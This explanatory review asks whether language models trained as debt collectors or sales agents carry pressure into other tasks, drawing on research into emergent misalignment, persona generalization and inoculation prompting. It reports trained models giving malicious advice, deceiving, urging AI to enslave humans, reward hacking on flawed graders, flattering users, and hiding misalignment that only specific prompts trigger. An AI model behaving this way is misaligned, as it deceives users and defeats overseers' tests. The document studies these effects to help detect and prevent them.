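# Do AI models tailored to sell or collect debts behave differently elsewhere?

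## What a commercial persona is and what counts as spillover

A commercial persona is a role, such as seller or debt collector, that a company gives a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to serve the company's commercial aims. Such roles reward persistence and sometimes pressure. Usually one company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, puts it to work with customers. Spillover is a change in the model's behavior outside the role, for instance when a collections model becomes pushy with someone who asks it for help with a CV. Spillover is hard to establish because most researchers have measured in-role behavior, meaning what the model does while it is selling or collecting.

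### One debt collector, three ways to build it

*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a debt-collection model named DebtGPT. Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group built it from Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model that anyone can download. DebtGPT has only negotiated with debtors simulated by another language model, but it is a useful example because the researchers published most of the details of how they made it.

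The easiest way to make a model act as a debt collector is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. One such prompt gives the model the name Zhang San, an employer ("Company A"), and the debtor's name, age, debt and days overdue. It sets out the terms the model can offer, with a discount that should usually be zero and at least 25 percent of the debt due up front. It then lists nine tactics, including "emotional appeasement", "ethical appeal" and "legal deterrent", and ends with notes that call for "a balance of pressure and empathy". A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model writes.

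In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example replies and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to write similar ones. For a debt collector, the natural examples are successful calls. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also working with Ant Group, simulated such calls. They had a large Qwen model negotiate with simulated debtors under various prompts, some strict and some gentle, scored each dialogue on both the creditor's recovery and the debtor's later finances, and kept the best. A smaller Qwen model trained on these dialogues recovered slightly more of the debt (88.3 percent against 87.2), but the index of the debtors' financial health fell from 0.79 to 0.43, even though the examples had been chosen partly for the debtor's finances.

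In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies rather than copying supplied ones. A scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is the amount of money recovered, training reinforces any tactic that recovers money, even if nobody would have put it in a script.

DebtGPT comes from a close relative of this method, direct preference optimization, which works from pairs of replies with one marked as better. At each turn the model drafts several replies. Another language model screens them for empathy, transparency and feasibility. The authors then simulate how the rest of the call would go after each surviving reply, and grade the whole call:

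reward = *a* × (quality of the agreement) + *b* × (experience of the debtor)

The first term measures how favorable the repayment deal is to the creditor, and the second is a language model's rating of how respectful and clear the call was. The weights *a* and *b* set the relative importance of the two terms. The preferred reply is the one that leads to the better call.

On 1,000 test debtors, the collection rate rose from 69.4 percent for plain Qwen3-8B to 79.5 percent for DebtGPT, while rated debtor satisfaction rose slightly from 7.17 to 7.29 out of 10. The collection rate counts what debtors agreed to pay, not what they would have paid. In one case, an unemployed debtor named Leo asks for a 10 percent discount. Plain Qwen3-8B grants it at once, then cuts the upfront payment to 15 percent when he pushes again. DebtGPT declines the discount, asks for 25 percent within a week, and settles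 for 20 percent within two weeks, still with no discount.

The direction of the change depends on how replies are scored, though. When Yang and colleagues dropped the simulated calls and ranked replies on the screening scores alone, the resulting model conceded too much, so its collection rate was only 65.4 percent, below the untrained model's. This softer collector came from the same base model and much the same technique as the firmer one.

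### Why firms tailor

Without tailoring, general models tend to be lenient debt collectors. Wang and colleagues compared 14 of them with two finance professionals. The professionals recovered 98.5 percent of the debt, while most of the models recovered less than 95 percent. The models also typically gave debtors far longer to pay the first quarter of the debt. The researchers suspect the models were lenient because they focused too much on harmony and agreement.

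Tannenbaum (2026) makes the matching argument about sales in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*. He says a general assistant sides with the buyer by comparing options, adding caveats and leaving the buyer free not to buy, whereas a merchant wants a representative who moves a suitable buyer to the next step. He thinks the assistant's reluctance is probably good for users, and concludes that merchants need a separate, openly commercial agent.

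Tannenbaum is founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, which operates a sales agent called Javo. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* discloses a commercial association with Javo. It also describes the Javo field trial, of which Tannenbaum is the sole author, as "independent".

He used three kinds of data. The first was a set of 279 first replies to people who seemed to be asking for buying advice, taken from a collection of conversations dated 2023 to 2025. Of these, 63 contained recommendation phrases, 109 contained qualifications such as "it depends", and none contained transaction wording such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". A stricter screen left 56 replies, again with no transaction wording. This is not very surprising, since an assistant that isn't connected to a shop can't add items to a cart. The second set, from 2026, suggests that much of the answer depends on the question. GPT-5.4 used transaction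 phrases in about 9.5 percent of its answers when the prompt itself contained words like "buy" or "book", but in none of its answers to the 221 prompts that asked for a recommendation.

The third, a small experiment, bears most directly on tailoring. Tannenbaum gave GPT-5-nano five invented shopping scenarios, once with a general assistant's instructions and once with a seller's. With the seller's instructions, the model offered a concrete next step in all five scenarios, up from two. It offered to do things it had no tool to do, such as ship a cable or hold a venue, in four scenarios, up from two. It made a clear and correct product choice in three scenarios under both sets of instructions. In one case, it recommended a 24-month contract to a buyer who might outgrow the office after six months, and offered to lock it in. With five scenarios, one run of each and no blind scoring, the experiment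 is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, a sales prompt could plausibly make a model try harder to close a sale without improving its advice.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum 2026), a field trial of a sales model called Javo, offers a stronger commercial case for training. Javo is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations, then given preference training that favored replies followed by progress toward a sale. On 100 live websites, visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a sales lead 21.6 percent more often than those who chatted with GPT-5.2 through the same interface and with the same tools. If that is right, firms have a large incentive to train a model rather than only prompt one. But the number is the vendor's own, and Tannenbaum claims no independent statistical review. It also fits poorly with the debt simulations of Yang and colleagues,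 where GPT-4o with only a prompt collected 85.5 percent, more than DebtGPT. Perhaps training is partly a way to get a large model's results from a small, cheap one.

### Five distances from the job

If a firm turns a model into a debt collector, by whichever method, and the model's behavior changes, the change could appear in tasks similar to debt collection or in very different ones.

The closest case is more pressure within the role itself. Examples are DebtGPT's firmness with Leo and the empty promises of the seller-prompted GPT-5-nano. Such behavior can do customers real harm, but it is not spillover because the model stays in its role.

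Other persuasive tasks are a step further from the model's original job. Spillover here would mean that a debt collection model also pressures people when the firm uses it to sell payment insurance or a charity uses it to ask for donations.

The next kind of case is an unrelated request made under the same prompt. For example, a debtor on the collections line asks for help with a job application, and the model adds a warning about credit records. Such cases are hard to judge because the model may just be following the collector prompt, which still applies.

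Research on persona generalization, the spread of a trait from the domain of training to other domains, offers a parallel for both of these. The examples here involve unsafe advice and flattery, not salesmanship. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice and found that they gave unsafe answers to do-it-yourself questions as well. The broad form of this, where narrow bad examples produce widespread bad behavior, is called emergent misalignment. Flattery spread even more easily. Models that learned it on legal questions flattered users about as much on financial, security and sports questions.

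If a model fine-tuned to collect debts has no system prompt and still answers a question about household budgeting by pressing the user to name a payment date, the behavior comes from its training, because there is no collector prompt to obey. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread by training models on four behaviors, including sycophancy, under 15 different system prompts, then checking each model under the other prompts and under none. Some behaviors appeared only under their training prompt. Others, especially those learned under a bland prompt like "You are a helpful assistant", appeared nearly everywhere.

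The most distant form of spillover is to a later model that learns from the first one's outputs. For example, a firm might train next year's general customer-service bot on saved calls from its debt-collection bot. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give some reason to take this seriously. They trained a Llama model on text from three other models that was meant to teach no particular trait, and Llama's traits shifted toward those of the model that wrote the text. The match was close for one source model (a correlation of 0.90), looser for another (0.71), and no better than chance for the third.

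### How a change travels

How far a persona's effects can spread depends on whether the persona is in the prompt or in the model's weights. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so its effects end with the conversation unless the logs are later used for training. Wang and colleagues took dialogues that one model produced under strict and gentle prompts and trained another model on them, which changed the second model's behavior lastingly. A deployer can prevent this by not training on the logs. Tannenbaum reports that conversations from the Javo trial were not used to train any model while the trial ran.

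Fine-tuning affects every conversation the fine-tuned copy has, but anyone else who downloads Qwen3-8B still gets the original. The people exposed are the customers of whoever runs the fine-tuned copy, and there can be many of them. A single frozen version of Javo chatted with about 452,000 visitors on sites ranging from fragrance shops to wealth advisers.

The more worrying case is reuse inside one firm. A lender might train a model on its best sales calls, then use the same model with a new system prompt on its hardship line, which people call because they cannot pay. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a prompt can suppress a trained habit without removing it, so the lender could be wrong to assume that the new prompt had reset the model. They fine-tuned a small model, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, then added a prompt that explicitly told it to refuse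 them. Acceptance fell from 100 percent to 26.2 percent, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

A persona that enters a developer's shared model can affect its behavior for everyone who uses it, including deployers who never wanted a sales bot. In a harmless-sounding case at OpenAI, a habit of mentioning goblins was rewarded under one "nerdy" persona and then appeared in other ChatGPT conversations. A deployer that tunes its own copy cannot cause this by itself. The developer would have to train the persona into the shared model or add the deployer's logs to its own training data.

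### What a good test needs

A test for spillover needs a baseline: the same model before tailoring, answering the same questions. If a prompt alone creates the persona, the baseline is the default persona, the helpful assistant a model presents when no system prompt gives it another role. Commercial evaluations often compare a product with its rival instead. Comparing Javo with GPT-5.2 helps a merchant choose a vendor, but it doesn't show what sales training changed. Tannenbaum also tested the untuned Qwen3-32B, which scored 5.73 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, compared with Javo's 7.01, and the training accounts for that difference.

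If the tailoring involved training, testers need a neutral control as well as a baseline, because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Hunter and colleagues trained three models toward each of 24 traits and measured changes in the other 23. As a control, they also trained the same models on data of the same form that targeted no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as the typical spillover. On average, training this model on other traits made it less caring toward users and more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the neutral data had the same effects to a lesser degree. Without a neutral control, a tester who fine-tuned it on collection calls and saw it become less caring would blame debt collection for something that fine-tuning does anyway.

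The tester also has to check that the model learned the role. Mukherjee and colleagues found that when a trait appears more often inside the training domain, it also appears more often outside it, so a model that barely learned to sell will look free of spillover.

Detecting spillover also requires measuring behavior outside the commercial role, which developers of commercial bots seldom do. Yang and colleagues report nine measures for DebtGPT, all of them about collection calls. Tannenbaum used a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks that the model must complete under store policy. Untuned Qwen3-32B passed 65 percent, and Javo, the sales-tuned version, passed 73 percent. A version of Javo trained without the 34,000 examples on limits, such as never inventing a discount and handing over to a human on request, did slightly better on the sales benchmarks but passed only 58 percent of the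 customer-service tasks. Sales training alone seems to have made the model worse at a related job, and the extra examples more than reversed the decline. Retail customer service is still close to selling, though, and very different from answering a question about medicine or a family budget.

A proper test of DebtGPT for spillover would compare it with plain Qwen3-8B and with a copy of Qwen3-8B given the same preference training on ordinary conversations unrelated to debt. Each model would answer the same everyday questions with the collector prompt, with a different prompt and with none. Yang and colleagues have released their code and data, so outsiders could run this test.

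## Why a trained role might spread or stay put

Whether DebtGPT would show spillover in such a test depends on how far the effects of fine-tuning extend beyond the training examples. Much of the research on this goes back to one experiment with computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, acted deceptively, and argued that AI should enslave humans. The term "emergent misalignment" comes from this experiment.

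In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Since the answers were the same, the difference must have come from the requests. Similarly, training a model on the same stern sentence to a debtor might change its behavior elsewhere a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the rest of the training example suggests about why the model wrote it.

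Later tests found some misalignment in the control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data and asked test questions with and without surrounding text about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time with that text and almost never without it. When GPT-4.1 was trained on secure code instead, the rate stayed near zero either way. For GPT-4o, the rate with the class text was only 0.3 percent. So, at least in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined some of the misalignment to conversations that resemble the training data.

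### What changed inside GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on data other than code can also produce broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including personal finance, law and car maintenance, and training on any of these sets had this effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, which is discouraging for sales, where misleading claims are usually subtle.

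Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving inaccurate answers. Its reasoning then sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a number, with no malicious text to imitate, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model could already represent.

To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. This autoencoder learned its features from the kind of text GPT-4o saw in its original training. The team then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and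 ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity increased on 44 test questions.

A feature could become more active without causing misaligned answers, so the researchers tested each of the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activations or subtracting it. Ten features stood out. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

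Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Strengthening a nasty character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which is what training rewards. But that character also does many other things, so the model becomes more likely to do them too.

None of the ten features represents a salesman or a bailiff, but the search was for features that control malice, not ordinary pushiness. Someone could run the same comparison on Qwen3-8B and DebtGPT to see which characters, if any, had become more active. This might also give an early warning, because the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

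The change also seemed easy to reverse. When the OpenAI team continued training the misaligned model on secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent within 35 small steps. The paper gives the number of examples used as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training the model instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors did not quite return to their original level, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

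A few hundred ordinary conversations might therefore let a lender remove the broad effects of collections training and keep much of the skill, but standard tests could miss effects that remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, after which it looked fine on standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41 percent of the total.

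Mixing good and bad data from the start hid more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless chat was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but it was misaligned 22.3 percent of the time with the Python formatting. In another test, a model was trained on recipes, and the seafood recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model behaved well when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

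A lender's data would probably also be mixed, with pressure in calls about overdue accounts and ordinary politeness elsewhere. If the recipe pattern carries over, the pressure could return when a customer mentions a bill but not appear in a test about medicine or travel.

### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, generalizes the idea of stored characters into a theory. It treats a language model as something like an author, and the assistant that users talk to as one of its characters. In this theory, training shifts the model's representation of who that character is rather than building the character from nothing.

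According to the persona selection model, each training example works as evidence. If the model trains on a reply *y* to a request *x*, characters who would have written *y* gain weight and characters who would not have written it lose weight. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character)

The last term is the character's weight before the example, and the middle term is how likely that character is to give that reply. A programmer who slips security holes into a client's code is unlikely to be a competent, ethical helper and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. But one who writes the same code because a teacher asked for it may just be helpful. This would explain the control in the original experiment.

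Applied to debt collection, the rule gives different predictions for honest persistence and dishonest pressure. Imagine that both an honest and a manipulative collector would remind a debtor that a payment is nine days late. The reminder favors neither character, so the odds between them stay the same. Now imagine that the manipulative collector is 200 times as likely to claim falsely that bailiffs are on their way. One such example multiplies the odds of the manipulative character by 200. (The 200 is invented, and real training is slower and messier. Marks and colleagues themselves consider a strict Bayesian reading of fine-tuning somewhat too strong.)

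Training on honest persistence should therefore push the assistant toward a character who is firm, businesslike and slow to concede. Outside the role, such a model might be curt or keep returning to a deadline the user would rather not discuss, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to start lying. Examples of false threats, however, are evidence of a character who will deceive people to get what an employer wants. That character would plausibly also invent a qualification for a CV or play down a risk when asked about a medicine.

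Marks and colleagues discuss a developer who wants an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know what the prompt is, or that it can't say. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on it makes the assistant more willing to lie in general. A collector has a similar choice when a debtor asks for a discount. It could reply "I'm not going to offer one at this stage" or "this company never gives discounts." Both replies refuse the discount, but if the company sometimes gives discounts, only the first is honest.

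Omissions are harder to interpret. A debt collector who never mentions a hardship plan unless asked might be manipulative or just following a script. Under the theory, the effect on the model's behavior elsewhere depends on which explanation the model assigns a higher probability, and a firm has no simple way to know which in advance.

One result complicates the prediction that harmless training data won't cause bad behavior elsewhere. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in the data was harmful, yet the model showed some emergent misalignment, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model picked up on malign intent in the odd answers. That may be right, but it makes the theory's predictions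 less definite. If odd tastes can count as evidence of malice, a developer can't be sure that relentless but truthful payment reminders won't.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the theory explains everything a model does, and one of their alternatives fits commercial training well. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism for switching between characters until one works. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even though no single character had that goal. A model rewarded for closed sales could learn something similar, being warm with one customer and stern with the next. Tests of the assistant's honesty or kindness might miss the effect of this training.

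### How far the training prompt is from the default

The persona selection model is mostly about what the replies imply, while Zhao and colleagues focus on the system prompt used during training. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, they propose that the default persona has some influence on every other role the model plays. Under this theory, if the training prompt calls up something close to the default, training alters that shared persona and the new behavior appears everywhere, but training under a prompt for a very different character mostly alters that character.

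They measure how well a behavior stays put with a quantity they call narrowness:

narrowness = (rate of the behavior under the training prompt) − (average rate under the other prompts)

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the tests the model can see and fails the hidden ones. Qwen3-4B trained to do this under "You are a helpful assistant" did it 69.0 percent of the time under that prompt and 69.5 percent under others, so its narrowness was −0.5 points and the behavior spread fully to the other prompts. In another experiment, models trained under three different prompts averaged 78.0 percent under their own prompt and 27.0 percent elsewhere, for a narrowness of 51 points. A value near zero can also mean that the model barely learned the behavior, so the two rates matter as well as the difference.

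The main study tested four behaviors: reward hacking, sycophancy, short reasoning, and mentions of goblins (borrowed from the OpenAI case). Zhao and colleagues trained each behavior with each of 15 prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Before this training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model with and without the prompt, averaged the activations at the end of the input for each condition, and compared the directions of the two averages.

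Prompts further from the default led to narrower behavior. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Very roughly, distance accounts for half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. (The paper's abstract states the relation backwards, saying that narrowness rises with similarity to the default.) The relation is stronger for some behaviors than others, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to predict how much a given behavior will spread.

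This correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained a model to respond to web text the same way with a role prompt as without one, then taught it the target behavior under that prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations they tried. For reward hacking under a "competitor" prompt, it fell from 34.6 to 2.0.

Earlier ordinary training can also make a role's behavior spread more. Zhao and colleagues trained models on one behavior with no system prompt, then on a second behavior under a role prompt. When both stages taught the same behavior, it ended up everywhere, since the first stage had already spread it. Cases with two different behaviors are more informative. Training first on goblin mentions lowered the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4, meaning the sycophancy was less confined to the role prompt. A lender that first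 fine-tunes a model on its house style with no system prompt, and then trains it to collect debts under a collector's prompt, may therefore get more spillover than from the second step alone.

One of the prompts does resemble a commercial role, asking the model to be "a merchant who specializes in connecting buyers and sellers". The competitor prompt, about someone "energized by contests and the pursuit of victory", also somewhat resembles a salesperson. But none of the prompts describes a debt collector, and none of the four behaviors is sales pressure. The merchant models learned to flatter users about arithmetic or to cheat on coding tests, so they provide little evidence about how a merchant's own habits would carry over to other settings.

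Still, if the theory is right, a collector trained under a distinctive prompt, with a name, an employer and a job to do, should carry less of its behavior into other conversations than one trained on the same calls under "You are a helpful assistant". A developer can easily start checking this by measuring the distance of several candidate prompts before training anything. None of the studies here tested the prediction on a collector.

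In the most closely related experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a fixed system prompt, then asked it general questions outside finance. They wanted the misbehavior to appear only with the training prompt.

| System prompt in training | Misaligned with that prompt | Misaligned with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% |
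| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |

The homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, is the only character among the four, and it contained the misbehavior best. The session number was equally unusual text, but it hardly changed who was speaking. So a debt collector's prompt probably has to describe a different character to keep the behavior contained, and adding account numbers and payment terms to the usual assistant may not be enough. Even with the homunculus, more than a quarter of the answers under other prompts were misaligned, which no lender would accept.

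For this reason Zhao and colleagues also propose a change to the training itself, persona-preserving regularization. While the model learns its task under the role prompt, a second term penalizes any change in how it responds without a system prompt:

total loss = task loss under the role prompt + penalty for departing from the original model under the default prompt

The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With it, the homunculus model was misaligned in 61.1 percent of answers under its own prompt but only 2.4 percent under other prompts. The penalty also helped when the training prompt was bland. In Qwen, reward hacking learned under "You are a helpful assistant" fell from 69.5 to 10.7 percent under other prompts and rose slightly under the training prompt. In Llama, it fell from 87.1 to 24.5 percent under other prompts, so the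 containment was far from complete. A simpler version, which mixes the original model's default answers into the training data, worked about as well.

In reinforcement learning, the regularizer instead nearly eliminated a form of cheating. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function that ran without error. After standard training, the model exploited this flaw in 42 to 55 percent of its answers, depending on the system prompt, even when the prompt told it not to. With the regularizer, the rate was at most 0.2 percent under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. The usual penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behavior under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost most of the accuracy gains.

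The cheating disappeared even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and the penalty made it less likely to try the exploit. The penalty could be very useful for a sales model that is rewarded for conversions and might learn to lie to customers. But it might also prevent the model from learning a forceful style that the firm wants and the default assistant would never use.

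Which layers of the network are trained may also matter. Mukherjee and colleagues studied unsafe advice by restricting fine-tuning to three consecutive layers. For the same rise in unsafe answers inside the training domain, changing earlier layers generally led to a larger rise outside it than changing deeper layers. This pattern held for all ten pairs of domains they compared. A developer could in principle try to keep a debt-collection role from spreading by training only the deeper layers, though the study tested domains of advice, not commercial roles.

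### Naming the unwanted trait in advance

Inoculation prompting is an easier but counterintuitive remedy. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. In a toy example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals.

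The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples, and the trained model was far less misaligned on ordinary questions. The same sentence also worked for reward hacking and for the unpopular tastes. The prompt has to describe the trait, since a similar one saying only that the model writes code for users had no effect. The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answers unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. Under the persona selection model, an assistant that writes bad code when told to be evil is only following instructions.

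The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when given programming tasks without the instruction. Likewise, a debt-collection model inoculated against general ruthlessness might treat the public well but still threaten debtors.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a selling role in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They collected replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views, kept those that were both persuasive and toxic, and trained a small Qwen model on 24,000 of them. A firm would face roughly the same problem if its most successful calls were also its nastiest. During training, they added instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". Four of the five instructions made the finished model less abusive than a baseline model that was trained normally and told to behave well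 only at test time. Persuasiveness ratings rose slightly, but they came from another language model, which may simply score polite arguments higher, and the researchers did not measure whether any reader changed their mind.

Small changes in the wording of the instruction can matter. On a sycophancy task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which bring out more of the trait before training tend to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the harmful trait at all, possibly because the model refuses. A developer that wants to inoculate a model against deceptive selling may find that the model won't sell deceptively on request, so the instruction gives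 little protection.

Inoculation also requires the developer to know the trait beforehand, and preliminary results suggest that its protection weakens with longer training. It made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, it left reward hacking at 23 to 45 percent and lost most of the gain in accuracy. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has nonetheless used it in the reinforcement learning of production models.

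The most important objection for commercial use is that some prompts can often still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt and gave them harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The misalignment came back, although the same prompts had no such effect on the original model. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for such answers. With that prompt in place, the model gave misaligned answers to quite different questions 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. The model wouldn't have written transcripts of human sales calls either, so training on them may also cause more misalignment than training on its own text.

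Some researchers have tried to close this gap by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that no user would type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), standard inoculation left 12 to 32 percent of answers misaligned when a user typed the name of the trait, and the invented token cut this to at most 8 percent. But the method failed on the persuasive and toxic Reddit replies, the data most like selling. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the boundary "leaky" because prompts that resembled the training context raised misalignment even when they didn't contain the invented token.

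A commercial deployer can hardly avoid prompts that resemble the ones used in training. Its collector will need instructions about debts, deadlines and firmness, and its neighboring services will use much of the same vocabulary. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that revived a suppressed behavior more strongly also produced internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. A lender could rank its own system prompts by this similarity, with the one for its hardship line probably near the top, and test the closest ones first.

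## Measured effects of training one trait on others

Theories of persona generalization explain why a trained role might spread, but give little indication of how far. Two studies from late 2026 provide some measurements. In October, Hunter and colleagues reported how strengthening one trait through training affects a model's other traits. In November, Mukherjee and colleagues reported how a single trait spreads from the topic it was trained on to other topics. A sales model could change in either way, becoming less caring in general or recommending a medicine as pushily as it recommends a phone contract.

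### From one trait to another

Hunter and colleagues took their 24 traits from personality psychology and AI safety. The traits include cooperation, care for the user, narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, as well as habits of reasoning and claims a model might make about itself, such as that it is sentient. Each trait has at least 100 test questions, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

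The researchers worked with three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small assistant; its base version, from before it became an assistant; and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced each trait in up to four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight sample answers placed in the conversation, with no training
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 sample answers
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward

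This gave 240 runs, since not every method suits every model. The researchers left out the 24 in which the target trait barely changed.

To measure spillover, they first convert each judge's score *s* into a logit:

*q* = (*s* + 0.5) / 101

logit(*q*) = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

The logit stretches the two ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40, while a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14, because a model that already shows a trait in nearly every answer has little room left to show it more. They then average over the test questions and divide by the standard deviation for that trait, which puts all the traits on a common scale. The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is a simple difference:

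S(*A* → *B*) = (score on *B* after inducing *A*) − (score on *B* before)

A spillover of 1 means that *B* rose by one standard deviation.

The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target (the median ratio was 0.27), and the ratio was similar for all four methods. Runs that moved the target further also tended to move the other traits further. Fifty examples is very little training by commercial standards, and Javo was trained on millions of conversations. It has presumably learned its role much more thoroughly, so its other traits may have moved more too, but nobody has checked whether the ratio holds at that scale. A single important trait can also change much more than the typical ratio suggests.

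A firm would like to know in advance which traits will change. The researchers compared several ways of forecasting how supervised fine-tuning on one trait affects others. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast ranks all the changes in the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the actual one.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
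|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

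The best method requires someone to have done the same training on another model, while using a system prompt takes much less work. A lender could write a collector's prompt, put the trait questions to the untrained model with and without it, and have a rough forecast in an afternoon. But the method in the third row does equally well while ignoring the target trait, so it isn't clear how much the prompt would help predict the effects of debt-collection training in particular.

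Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the prompt, even though it is much more capable than the three models in the study and could read the test questions and the judge's instructions. Giving it a theory to reason from, including the persona selection model, didn't clearly help. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions from first principles about whether training a model for a sales role will change its behavior elsewhere.

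Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also changed different traits. Hunter and colleagues say the persona selection model doesn't explain this difference. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its best calls and then rewards it for closed sales would have to test it after each stage.

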